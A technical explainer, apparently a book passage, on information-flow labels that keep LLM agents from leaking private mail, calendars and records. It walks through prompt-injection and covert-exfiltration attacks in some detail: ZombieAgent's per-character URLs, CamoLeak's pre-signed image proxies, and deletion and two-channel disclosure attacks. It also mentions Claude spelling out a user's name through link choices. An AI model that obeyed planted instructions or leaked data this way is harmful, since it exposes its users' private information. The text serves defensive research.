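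The task that Dana actually wanted is more awkward. Suppose Li is her manager and the agent summarises three mails:

- Omar's mail: {Dana, Omar, Li}
- a mail from Priya: {Dana, Priya}
- the attacker's mail: {Dana, attacker}

The summary's reader set is the intersection of the mails' reader sets, {Dana}, so sending it to Li fails the reader check. Removing the attacker's mail wouldn't help, because Li isn't allowed to read Priya's mail either. FIDES can still send Li the summary because it keeps the mails in variables, so the decision to write to Li depends only on Dana's request and satisfies the trusted-action rule.

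The isolated model that writes the summary reads the planted instructions, which Costa and colleagues note could make it return an empty summary. The instructions could also make it copy a passage from Priya's mail that Dana would not have shown to Li. The policy would let that passage through because Dana chose the recipient.

### When the attacker is a genuine correspondent

Karl works for a supplier and has exchanged mail with Dana for years. He would like to know what Omar thinks of his firm's latest offer, so he asks Dana's agent. His message has the reader set {Dana, Karl}. The reader check gives these results for possible replies:

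| Content of the reply to Karl | Reader set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from Karl's own mail | {Dana, Karl} | allowed |
| The same quotation and a sentence from Omar's mail | {Dana, Karl} ∩ {Dana, Omar, Li} = {Dana} | blocked |
| A free afternoon from Dana's private calendar | {Dana} | blocked |
| A delivery address from the company's public website | everyone | allowed |

A list of approved contacts would allow all four replies, because Karl is on it.

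The quotation passes only if the software inserts it from a variable. If the model retypes it after reading Omar's mail, the copy gets the label {Dana}.

Email threads need more care because replies often quote earlier messages. Suppose Dana forwards Karl's question to Omar, Omar answers above it, and the agent later replies to Karl from that thread. The agent's new text may be harmless, but the email also sends Karl Omar's quoted answer. The software therefore has to join the labels of every quoted message and attachment to the label of the new text.

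Karl could also forge an email from Omar. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses with a DMARC policy, a domain owner's published instructions for handling forged mail. Even without this authentication, forgery gains Karl little under the reader check. If the agent replies to Omar's address, Omar gets the reply. If the forged email directs replies to Karl's address, the software computes the audience as {Karl}.

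Labels can block sharing that the user wants. In the calendar example, Dana probably wants Karl to know when she is free, but no label on her calendar includes him. She would have to approve the release or give the agent a rule for sharing free times.

### Copied recipients and tools that read while sending

The audience of an email is everyone in the To, Cc and Bcc fields, so a reply to all can fail the check because of one person someone else copied in earlier. The software can suggest removing that person. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if the list of recipients stays the same, letting the agent read more documents won't help. A join never adds readers, so the message will keep failing until someone authorises it or the software transforms the data under an approved rule.

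A reader set can also be too outdated or too broad to catch a wrong address. *Sentinel*, a checker described in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), requires every recipient's account to be active, which would catch a former employee still on the budget's access list. It also flags a contact who has the same name as a project member, which helps when labels cover a whole company and both people are therefore permitted readers.

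Some tools read data and send it in a single call. A forwarding tool might take only a message number and an address, neither of which is private. If the agent has read nothing else, its context is labeled as readable by everyone, and a check on the arguments would let the agent forward Omar's mail to Karl.

APPA addresses this by having each tool declare in advance what kind of data it will read. Let S be the context's reader set and S(f) the declared reader set of the data that tool f reads. The tool may run only if

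R ⊆ S ∩ S(f).

For Omar's email, this becomes {Karl} ⊆ everyone ∩ {Dana, Omar, Li}, which is false. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checks only the label before the call authorises the email and detects the confidential data afterwards.

APPA also checks the tool's actual result before the model sees it, in case the declaration was wrong. This check keeps the labels on later messages accurate, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. FIDES adds the labels of stored data to a tool's result only after the policy check has passed. A developer who gives FIDES a forwarding tool therefore has to write a policy that looks up the message's label before allowing the call.

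### Group channels

An agent in a team's Slack channel may have access to one member's calendar, private messages and health records, while a dozen colleagues can see everything it posts. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for this setting, requires each private fact an agent shares to be appropriate for every person who receives it, so five facts and twelve recipients make sixty pairs to judge. The tested agents disclosed substantially more private information in group conversations than in one-on-one conversations.

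A reader check covers all sixty pairs with one comparison between the channel's members and the message's reader set. The difficulty is label creep. Once the model has read Dana's private calendar, the agent can't post the model's output in any channel that includes anyone besides Dana.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, moves the comparison to an earlier point, when the software chooses which of the agent's memories to show the model. Each memory F has an audience Aud(F), the people present in the conversation where the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the software shows the model that memory only if

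V ⊆ Aud(F).

Suppose the agent stores one fact from a chat with Dana and Li and another from a chat with Dana, Li and Omar. It is allowed to pass both facts to the model when Dana and Li are talking alone, but only the second when Omar is present.

This rule also prevents the memories from blocking the reply. Everyone present may read all the memories shown to the model and anything derived from them, so a reply to the same people passes the reader check, provided no private data has entered the context by another route.

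If the software can't tell who is present, Liu's system shows the model only public memories. It gives the same "not found" response for a memory that doesn't exist and one that the people present aren't allowed to see. It also withholds stored summaries that combine facts from several audiences from everyone but the owner, because nobody can check such a summary fact by fact.

No forbidden memory reached the model in any of Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu notes that this result follows from the rule itself and does not measure resistance to real attacks. The rule also withholds more than necessary. For example, if Li and Omar each told the agent the same thing in separate chats, the agent can't use that fact when both are present. The rule controls only what the model reads, so the agent still needs a reader check before it sends anything to a different conversation.

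Members of a channel may have their own agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counts a violation when connections between agents expose a value to someone who isn't authorised to receive it, even if the first agent to receive it was authorised. Suppose Li's assistant automatically passes project messages to Priya's. Dana's agent must then either count Priya as part of the audience or send the label with the message so that Li's assistant can apply it.

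### Documents that people share later

The audience of a sent email is mostly settled, but a document's audience can change at any time. Let A(t) be the people who can open a document at time t, and S(D) the reader set of everything anyone has written in it. The document is safe as long as

A(t) ⊆ S(D) at every time t.

A document's reader set S(D) and its audience can both change. When the agent adds text with the reader set S(c), S(D) becomes S(D) ∩ S(c), and the software must compare the new set with the current audience. When the agent shares the document with someone new, that person must be in S(D), just as a new channel member must be allowed to read the earlier messages.

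Suppose the agent writes Dana's summary in a document that only she and Li can open. The write passes the reader check because the summary's reader set is {Dana, Li}. If Dana later asks the agent to share the document with Omar, the check fails. But if Li adds Omar through the document service's own menu, the agent's software isn't involved, so it can't stop her. Kravchenko and colleagues leave such outside changes to access lists out of their model.

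A reasonable rule is to count everyone who gains access without a further decision by a permitted reader, including anyone with an open link and anyone the document's folder admits automatically. A more cautious rule would assume that anyone who can share the document might share it with everybody, but that would limit the agent to public text in most shared documents. It would also be stricter than the treatment of email, since Li could forward an email to Omar just as easily. A company that includes Li in a reader set already relies on her to handle the data properly.

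The document service could enforce more than this if it stored the label with the file and checked it whenever anyone changed the sharing settings. Without that support, the agent's software can only look up the current audience before each write and warn Dana if the audience has grown since the last write to include people the label doesn't allow.

Removing a reader doesn't undo a disclosure. *AuthorityLens* (2026) counts removal from a private channel as successful if it blocks new reads, even though the person keeps any copies they have already downloaded. Similarly, if Omar had access to the document for an hour, the software should assume that he has the summary. Deleting the text may not restore the document's old label either, because many services keep earlier versions.

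### Three attacks without prompt injection

An attacker can create a shared document and ask the agent to work on it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks of this kind in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In each one, the attacker writes to an agent whose job includes answering other people. None of the attacks plants instructions to override the user's.

In the main scenario, which uses invented people, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health records, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants them. The agent follows a defence from *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), which used repeated simulations to improve attacks and defences against each other. The defence is a prompt with two states. When someone requests information, the agent must check the sender's identity, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for an answer from the owner's authenticated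 account. This worked well against false claims of consent, but the checks start only if the model recognises a request for information.

- **Disclosure as joint work.** Emily shares a Notion page, a kind of online document, with a section for Jane's professional notes. The agent treats the section as ordinary collaboration and fills it with details from Mark's records. The data leaves through the page edit, and the consent procedure never starts.
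- **Disclosure by deletion.** Emily's page lists true and false statements about Mark, and she asks the agent to remove the incorrect ones. The statements that remain are the true ones. Emily needs some prior knowledge to write a plausible list.
- **Disclosure across two channels.** Emily's email asks only for a short confirmation, while a separate page asks for the details. The agent doesn't connect the two, and the data leaves through the page.

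The reader check would block the joint-work and two-channel attacks if Mark's records had the reader set {Mark, Jane}. Emily isn't in that set, but she can read both pages and so would see any edit to them. The check examines each edit separately, so it doesn't need to recognise a request or connect the email with the page.

The deletion attack is harder to stop. The check blocks the agent from rewriting the whole page, because the new text comes from a context that includes Mark's records and therefore has their label. But if the agent deletes one false statement at a time, it sends no private text, and its choice of statements reveals the information. To block this implicit flow, the software would have to treat deletion as a sink and check the label of the decision to delete as well as the labels of the arguments.

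### How FlowSeal checks a message

Shim and colleagues built a defence called FlowSeal, which combines labels with a second model's judgement. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the software registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people authorised to receive it. It can take these provenance labels from sources such as email contacts or document permissions.
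2. An interceptor, a piece of code between the agent and its tools, examines every tool call. It scans what the agent reads for registered records. Text derived from several records needs authorisation for all of them.
3. When the agent writes or shares something, the interceptor identifies the destination. It allows destinations the owner trusts and blocks those on a blacklist. For any other destination, it looks for records that the destination isn't authorised to receive.
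4. If it finds any, it gives those records and the proposed text to a separate model. That model answers only whether the text is safe, meaning that nothing in it derives from the records.

The agent also gets instructions and tools for listing protected records and asking their owner for consent. The interceptor runs even if the agent ignores them.

Leaving aside trusted and blacklisted destinations, FlowSeal allows a message if

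R ⊆ S or J(c) = safe,

where J(c) is the separate model's judgement of the text c. The judgement lets through harmless text that a plain reader check would block, such as a reply that only confirms a meeting time.

### What the tests found

Shim and colleagues ran their main tests on 105 scenarios from the simulation benchmark, three times each, with ten simulated applications. They adapted another 378 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy in agents' actions, and 571 from ConVerse, which tests conversations between agents. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-R1 judged most of the results. The table gives the average share of sensitive items leaked in the main tests:

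| Attack | Two-state prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deletion | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's discussion gives 38.5% for the two-channel attack under the prompt, but its results table gives 43.8%. The improvement is large with either figure. Across all eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items, with the highest rate on the ConVerse scenarios. The joint-work result also held when the agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with about 60% of items leaked under the prompt and less than 2% under FlowSeal.

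To measure usefulness, Shim and colleagues wrote 105 harmless requests, such as one from Emily for general advice on supporting Mark. The agent completed 72.4% of them with FlowSeal. The best of the five other defences, a simpler consent prompt, reached 75.9% but let 31.8% of items leak in the joint-work attack. With the two-state prompt, the agent completed only 44.7%.

These requests needed no private data, so they don't show how well FlowSeal handles permitted sharing. In a separate test, the data's owner agreed to the disclosure whenever asked. With FlowSeal, the agent shared 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often. An agent using FlowSeal would therefore often withhold data it is allowed to send.

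Further tests removed or changed one part of FlowSeal at a time:

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked in the joint-work attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Separate model replaced by always blocking | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate model replaced by always allowing | 24.9% | 79.4% |

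The always-blocking version is close to a plain reader check, and it completed none of the harmless tasks. This result overstates how often reader checks in general prevent harmless tasks, because FlowSeal treats every registered record as already read when the agent starts, and the owners in this test ignored all requests for consent. A system that kept Mark's records in variables could write general advice without reading them, and the reply to Emily would pass the check based on its label alone.

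The guidance also matters more than Shim and colleagues suggest. When they removed it but kept the interceptor and the separate model, leaks rose from 0.5% to 8.8%, so some of FlowSeal's protection evidently depends on the agent following the guidance. They describe the guidance as not critical to security, because the interceptor still runs if the agent ignores it.

### The test on live accounts

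Shim and colleagues also tried the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data. They compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, a defence from *Privacy in Action* (2025), and used that paper's live test environment. PrivacyChecker has a model describe each transfer of information, including its sender, recipient and purpose, and judge whether it is appropriate. The agent leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items with PrivacyChecker and none with FlowSeal.

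PrivacyChecker only gave advice in this test, so the agent could write to the page even after a negative judgement. The live comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of FlowSeal's labels from the effect of its ability to block. *PiSAs* (2026) used PrivacyChecker more strictly, as a filter that removes or generalises inappropriate information before an agent's message is sent. Blocking writes that PrivacyChecker judged inappropriate would still not have stopped every leak, because in one recorded run it approved the disclosure after the attacker's page described it as coordination of medical treatment.

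The test also counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in a Notion write. In the recorded run, the agent wrote out the entries it had verified, so that leak would be counted. An agent that only deleted the false entries might reveal just as much without adding to the count. The 0% result shows that FlowSeal stopped verbatim disclosure, but it gives little evidence about disclosure by deletion alone. FlowSeal's published algorithm also allows any call that isn't classed as a read, write or share, so a developer must make sure deletion is classed as a write.

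### What the theorem guarantees

Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never writes text derived from a protected record to an unauthorised destination, unless the separate model wrongly classifies the text as safe. In their proof, every write passes through the interceptor, and text derived from a protected record has a label that an unauthorised destination doesn't satisfy, so the write can go ahead only if the model classifies the text as safe.

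Under the theorem, confidentiality therefore depends on the accuracy of a language model. That model has an easier task than the agent because it receives only the records and the proposed text, not Emily's explanations. But Emily can still influence the text by what she asks the agent to write. Shim and colleagues report that the model sometimes misses paraphrases, and suggest that an attacker could split one fact over several messages that each look harmless. A plain reader check would block each of those messages.

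The guarantee also covers only registered records. In one ConVerse run, the agent disclosed a health detail that nobody had registered, and the interceptor let it through, which amounts to treating unlabelled data as public. A default label restricting everything in Mark's file to Mark and Jane would have protected the detail.

The separate model makes most sense for Dana's mail when a mistake would do little harm, such as in a reply to a colleague about meeting times. A strict reader check, with a person deciding on exceptions, gives a firmer guarantee for salary data or medical records.

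Shim and colleagues distinguish FlowSeal from FIDES by stating that "All policy enforcement of FIDES are performed by the LLM backend". Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES contradicts this. Code in the planning loop, not the model, tests each tool call against the policy, whereas FlowSeal leaves a decisive step to a model.

Whether FIDES would stop the three attacks depends on how a developer sets it up. If Emily's messages arrive through a mail tool, they count as untrusted. Once the model has read one, adding Mark's details to a file she can open would fail both the trusted-action rule and the reader check. If the developer passes her messages to the model as user requests, they count as trusted by default. The tested policy for adding text to files allows any action that passes either rule, so it would then allow the disclosure. Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their experiments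 because it serves a different purpose and did not fit their benchmark. They therefore have no measured leak rate to support the claim that it is vulnerable.

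## Leaks through the agent's choices

Most of the leaks described so far sent private text, or an encoded copy of it, to someone not allowed to read it. An agent can also reveal private data by choosing between actions that contain none, as Claude did when it spelled out a user's name by following one link per letter. If Dana's mailbox holds a six-digit sign-in code, her agent could reveal it the same way by opening a stranger's public pages, numbered 0 to 9, in the order of the code's digits.

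An agent creates an explicit flow when it copies data into a message or URL, and an implicit flow when its choice of action reveals the data. That choice may be which page to open, whether to reply, or, as in the attack on Mark's records, which statements to delete from a shared page.

### ZombieAgent

After attacks such as ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it received them, so an attacker could no longer make it add private data to the end of one. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a way around this rule.

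The attacker's email contained 37 complete URLs, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the email, found private data in the mailbox and opened the URL for each character of that data in turn. OpenAI's servers sent the requests before the user saw an answer. The rule allowed all of them because ChatGPT had not changed any of the URLs.

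A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, so each request could carry log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. A six-digit code takes six requests, one for each digit. The code contains only log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 19.9 bits, so an attacker who encoded it more efficiently would need just four requests. The number falls further as the attacker prepares more URLs:

| Prepared URLs | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit code |
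|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

Embrace The Red suggests that an attacker could extend the method to thousands of URLs. With 1,000 pages, each page could stand for three digits of the code.

Requests don't always arrive in order, so Radware also prepared a separate URL for each character in each position. A block of ten letters and digits needs 36 × 10 = 360 URLs. This version would get past a ban on opening the same URL twice, because the agent never repeats a URL within a block.

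Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. In another version of the attack, a malicious file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and the leak recurred whenever the user sent a message. Even a channel that carries five bits per request can leak a lot of data if the agent keeps using it.

The index of public URLs doesn't close this channel, because OpenAI designed it only to prevent leaks "through the URL itself".

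### CamoLeak

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the same method with images in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. The attacker hid instructions in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot read the instructions and could also read that user's private repositories.

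GitHub's content security policy blocked images from outside domains. GitHub displays outside images in documents through a proxy called Camo, which fetches each image from its original server. Camo accepts only URLs with a cryptographic signature from GitHub, so a model can't invent a working URL that contains private data.

The attacker obtained signed addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. Copilot then wrote an answer with a series of images that spelled out private text, and Camo requested the images from the attacker's server. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual.

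Camo acted as a relay, and its signature check failed in the same way as OpenAI's ban on altering URLs. Both safeguards restricted which addresses the model could use, but the model could still leak data through the order in which it used them. In the demonstrations, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw and the results of a search for cloud access keys.

The researcher found the flaw in June 2025, and by 14 August GitHub had fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether. *CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.6 out of 10.

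### Labelling a URL that the model has chosen

How the software labels the chosen URL determines whether a reader check stops ZombieAgent. Suppose the email containing Dana's sign-in code has the reader set {Dana, the sign-in service} and the attacker's email has {Dana, attacker}. Once both emails are in the model's context, the context label is {Dana}. The model then generates a request to open the attacker's page for the digit 7, so the audience is {attacker}.

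In the simple version of FIDES, every argument the model writes gets the context label. The URL's reader set is therefore {Dana}, and the check blocks the request. It would also block requests for the other nine digits' pages, so the attacker learns nothing about the code. The label applies even though the attacker wrote the URL, because it covers everything that could have influenced the model's choice.

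A different design labels text by where it was copied from. The software finds the URL in the attacker's email and gives it that email's reader set, {Dana, attacker}. The request passes the check, as do the requests for the remaining digits. The label is correct for the URL's text, which the attacker wrote, but it doesn't cover why the model chose that URL.

The full version of FIDES can have the same problem, because the content of a variable keeps its stored label and the planner doesn't add the context label. Suppose the attacker's URLs are in variables, and the model has read the sign-in code and the planted instructions. The model's choice of variable can depend on the code, but the chosen URL still has the reader set {Dana, attacker} and passes the check.

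Storing image addresses in variables so that Dana can see photographs of projectors carries this risk. In CamoLeak, Copilot also added a random number to each address to avoid cached copies. Software that labels text by its origin could treat that number as new text and block the request, but the attacker could have prepared several addresses for each character instead.

A stricter check adds the label of the choice. Let S(a) be the stored reader set of the argument and C the context's reader set when the model names the variable. The request may go ahead only if

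R ⊆ S(a) ∩ C.

For the attacker's page, S(a) ∩ C = {Dana, attacker} ∩ {Dana} = {Dana}, so the check blocks the request. It also blocks the projector photographs, because the model chose them after reading the budget. The developer has to decide whether the photographs are worth the risk of an implicit flow.

Some agents run a program that a model wrote before any private data was available. Suppose such a program opens a supplier's page for large projects if Dana's budget is above 50,000, and the page for small projects otherwise. Both URLs are fixed and public, so a check on the URLs alone allows either request. The supplier then learns from the site's log whether the budget is above 50,000.

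To prevent this, the software has to track the branch where the program chooses between the two pages, and give every action inside it the label of the value the program tested. Here that label is {Dana, Li, Priya}, which excludes the supplier, so the check blocks both requests. Treating the whole run as a single step also works, but it blocks even requests that don't depend on the budget.

### Tool calls without arguments

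Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule checks the label on an argument, so it has nothing to check in a call without arguments. Such a call can still reveal something. Suppose Dana's agent has one tool that marks her as available on a public page and another that marks her as busy, and neither takes an argument. If the agent chooses between them after reading her private calendar, the page reveals something about the calendar. Planted instructions could also make the agent use the two tools as 0 and 1, and 20 calls would then be enough to spell out the sign-in code.

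FIDES does label the choice of tool, but its trusted-action rule uses only the integrity part of that label. The reader check should use the confidentiality part as well. If S₀ is the reader set of the tool choice and S₁, …, Sₙ are the reader sets of the arguments, the full check is

R ⊆ S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

For a call without arguments, this becomes R ⊆ S₀. Reading Dana's calendar makes S₀ = {Dana}, so the agent can't use either tool on its own afterward. The audience R must also include anyone who can see that the call happened, even if they can't read what it sent.

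### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues knew that FIDES could leak data through the agent's choices, and decided to prove a guarantee that does not cover such leaks, called explicit secrecy. The stronger alternative is noninterference. Both guarantees compare two versions of the data that the agent's tools can reach, d₁ and d₂, which have the same public data but may differ in their private data. An observer can see every change to the public data, such as a new entry in a website's log.

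For explicit secrecy, we run the agent on d₁, record its actions, and repeat exactly those actions on d₂. For noninterference, we run the agent separately on each version. Both properties require the public data to end up the same for d₁ and d₂.

Let d₁ =ₗ d₂ mean that d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, and let g be the combined effect of the recorded actions. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

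For noninterference, let g₁ be the effect of the actions that the agent takes on d₁, and g₂ the effect of those it takes on d₂. The requirement is then that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g₁(d₁) =ₗ g₂(d₂).

Suppose Dana's code starts with 7 in d₁ and with 3 in d₂. On d₁, the agent opens page 7. Repeating that action on d₂ opens page 7 again, so the logs match and explicit secrecy holds. But a separate run on d₂ would open page 3, which violates noninterference. If the agent instead uses a tool that forwards a numbered email to the attacker, repeating the call on d₂ sends a different code, which violates both properties.

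The formal definition also permits some leaks that involve no implicit flow. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, the recorded actions include the exact text of every argument. If the LLM reads the code and writes it into a URL, repeating the action on d₂ sends the same text, which satisfies the definition. FIDES would still block this request because it gives the URL the context label.

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any tool call that may change public data after a call that may have read private data. Once Dana's agent had read the budget, it couldn't update a public page, even with fixed text that has nothing to do with money. Costa and colleagues regard explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, which TaintDroid and web browsers have also adopted.

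This objection is strongest when the only labels are public and secret. If labels are instead sets of allowed readers, the agent could still write to Li, who may read everything in the context. The simple version of FIDES already blocks most calls to outsiders, because every argument gets the context label. Noninterference would add more restrictions to the full version, where variables let the agent send public text after reading private data.

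Costa and colleagues say that an observer could infer only limited information from an agent's decisions. That is reasonable for one decision by an agent doing its normal work, but it underestimates the risk when an attacker can plant instructions, since the ZombieAgent attack could spell out text of any length.

### The LLMbda calculus

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also criticises explicit secrecy, calling it "weakest precisely where data and control are interchangeable". That describes an LLM agent well, because text the model reads as data can determine what it does next. The paper proposes a small programming language for agents, based on the lambda calculus, a mathematical model of computation with functions. A program in this language can send text to a model, run code the model returns, and start a separate conversation.

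The language tracks branches with a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of all values that determined which part of the program is running. The label starts as public. If the program branches on Dana's budget, the label becomes {Dana, Li, Priya} inside the branch, and every result produced there gets a label at least that restrictive. Code written by a model runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if the model had read the budget, its code starts with the budget's label.

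A program can also leak data through a branch that it doesn't take. Suppose a program tells a model that Dana's project is small, and corrects this to "large" only if the budget is above 50,000. It then asks the model to describe the project for a supplier. If the budget is above 50,000, the correction gives the conversation the budget's label, so the description can't go to the supplier. Otherwise, nothing private enters the conversation, and the supplier receives a description of a small project and so learns that the budget isn't above 50,000.

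The calculus prevents this by forbidding a private branch from adding to a public conversation. When the budget is above 50,000, the program stops at the correction. The supplier may still learn one bit from whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lacked this safeguard, which allowed a program to repeat the leak any number of times.

CaMeL also leaked information through its retries. When a program failed, the model used the error message to write another one, but the new attempt started without the labels of the data that had influenced that message. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but this gives no formal guarantee.

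### What the probabilistic guarantee leaves out

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so two runs can differ even if all their data is the same. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the possible final results. Suppose μ gives these probabilities for one version of the private data and ν gives them for another. If some runs never finish, the probabilities add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that some third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, satisfies

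μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

for every result q that the observer can distinguish.

The theorem rules out an agent that always answers "yes" for one private value and always answers "no" for the other, because ω would have to give each answer a probability of 1, for a total of 2. It allows an agent that always answers "done" for one private value and never finishes for the other, because giving "done" a probability of 1 covers both cases. In the second case, someone who waits long enough can still guess the value.

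Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of leak. If the two versions fail to finish with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the statistical distance between their results is at most (p₁ + p₂)/2. This distance is 0 if the results have the same probabilities and 1 if an observer can always tell them apart. In the "done" example, the distance is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. If both versions fail to finish 2% of the time, it is at most 0.02. For programs that always finish, the theorem guarantees full noninterference.

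Garby and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-verification program. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, even when an attacker controls its output. But it covers only the final state of the conversation and the program's final value, and it assumes that all tools and data sources are part of the program. A real agent contacts outside servers while it is still running.

This difference matters if a program stalls on purpose. Suppose a program opens public pages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. After each page, it compares the page number with a private two-digit figure and enters an endless loop if they match. Every request happens outside the private branch, so its label is public. The last page in the server's log reveals the figure, but the theorem doesn't rule this out because the program never produces a final result.

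Holding back outgoing actions until the program has finished would prevent this leak. The calculus's email example does this by queuing messages. Queuing works for emails, but not for requests for web pages that the program needs to read before it can continue.

Garby and colleagues also tested whether an agent remains useful under such strict tracking. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real data. Errors during testing therefore reveal nothing private. On simulated banking tasks without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 of 48 for CaMeL with its policies switched on.

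This result weakens the claim that strict tracking makes agents useless, but it doesn't refute Costa and colleagues' argument about confidentiality. The tests measured completed tasks and successful prompt injections, not how much the agent's choices revealed. Randori can also relabel some untrusted data as trusted, which helped it complete more tasks. Garby and colleagues prove that this relabelling doesn't weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

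### Timing and message size

An observer can learn from when an agent acts as well as from what it does. Suppose a program opens a public page, processes all of Dana's private invoices and then opens another page on the same website. The site's owner can estimate the number of invoices from the delay. Both requests have public addresses and happen whatever the invoices contain, so tracking branches doesn't prevent this leak.

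Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and network packet length from their model. The final results that Garby and colleagues compare don't include time or traffic size either, so neither guarantee covers leaks through timing or traffic size.

A message's size can leak information even when the recipient is a permitted reader. If the agent sends Li an encrypted summary, the network operator can't read it but can see its length. A reader check on the text passes because the audience is {Li}. If the software treated the length as separate data, the length's audience would include the network operator, and the check would block every private message that crossed that network.

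Padding messages with extra data is more practical. If the software pads every message to one of eight sizes, the size of each message reveals at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Using fewer sizes reveals less but requires more padding for short messages. Sending messages only at fixed times limits what their timing reveals, but Dana would have to wait for the next sending time even for a one-line reply.

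## Releasing private data on purpose

Dana sometimes wants her agent to send people information that the reader check blocks. The more the agent reads, the fewer people are allowed to see what it writes. Eventually, someone has to decide to release a piece of private data to a person outside its reader set. Researchers call this declassification.

Suppose the agent summarises five files, and Dana has shared each one with a different colleague. If cᵢ is the colleague who can read file i, the summary's reader set is

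{Dana, c₁} ∩ {Dana, c₂} ∩ … ∩ {Dana, c₅} = {Dana}.

After the second file, the set contains only Dana. Although each colleague may read a fifth of the material, none may read the summary.

### Why better labels are not enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this growth can defeat the purpose of tracking, because labels that cover every source no longer distinguish one text from another. It proposes three lines of research. One would replace fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. Another would remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. The third would look inside the model for a simpler description of how it works that software could use to track the data.

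Kravchenko and colleagues keep the full join and focus on what the agent can do after a block. Their system, APPA, searches for a permitted way to finish the task, such as asking for approval or reading the restrictive file in a temporary copy of the conversation. They consider the two approaches compatible because APPA could use more precise labels if a sound method produced them.

More precise labels help only when a source did not affect the text. If Dana's summary actually draws on all five files, {Dana} is the correct label, and better tracking will not let a colleague read it.

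A developer can also divide the work among several agents, so that fewer of them see private data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the benefit in a simulation without a language model. Each task had up to 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. An agent that received such data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The researchers calculated the share of calls that brought in sensitive data or were made by an agent already carrying the label.

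Using more agents lowered this share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents need more connections, and someone has to monitor each connection. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Routing everything through a central agent needs fewer connections, but that agent picks up the label of whatever it forwards. With four sensitive calls per task, the share was about 5 percentage points higher with a central agent than with the best arrangement.

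Even the best arrangement left some calls restricted by earlier ones, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification. Their simulation had only two labels and no variables, so it doesn't show how often an agent like FIDES would need to release data.

### The argument for robust declassification

FIDES lets the user's request justify a release. For mail and chat, it allows a call if

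R ⊆ S or t = trusted,

where t is the integrity label on the decision to make the call. The second condition expresses robust declassification, the assumption that Dana intends what she asks for. Kravchenko and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers for the idea. The argument for it depends on four premises:

1. Dana has the right to release the data.
2. Dana wrote the message that the software treats as hers.
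3. The agent's decision to send the data follows from that message.
4. Dana knows what the agent will disclose, and to whom.

If all four hold, a failed reader check only means that Dana is making an exception, and the software should let her make it. The integrity label helps establish that the decision follows from her message, because it rules out planted instructions in data labelled as untrusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still misread the user's intentions or make unnecessary calls, even when all its data is trusted.

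The label also can't show whether Dana has the right to release the budget. She is allowed to read it, but Priya may be the one who decides who else can. A plain reader set lists them both in the same way, so the software treats them as equally entitled to release the file. The owner-based labels of Myers and Liskov would record who decides, and Dana's request alone could not override Priya's policy.

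How Dana phrases the request affects whether she knows beforehand what Omar will learn. She knows exactly if she quotes the sentence to send. But if she asks the agent to send whatever is useful about the project, she may find out only afterwards that it used information from the budget.

### When a link supplies the user's message

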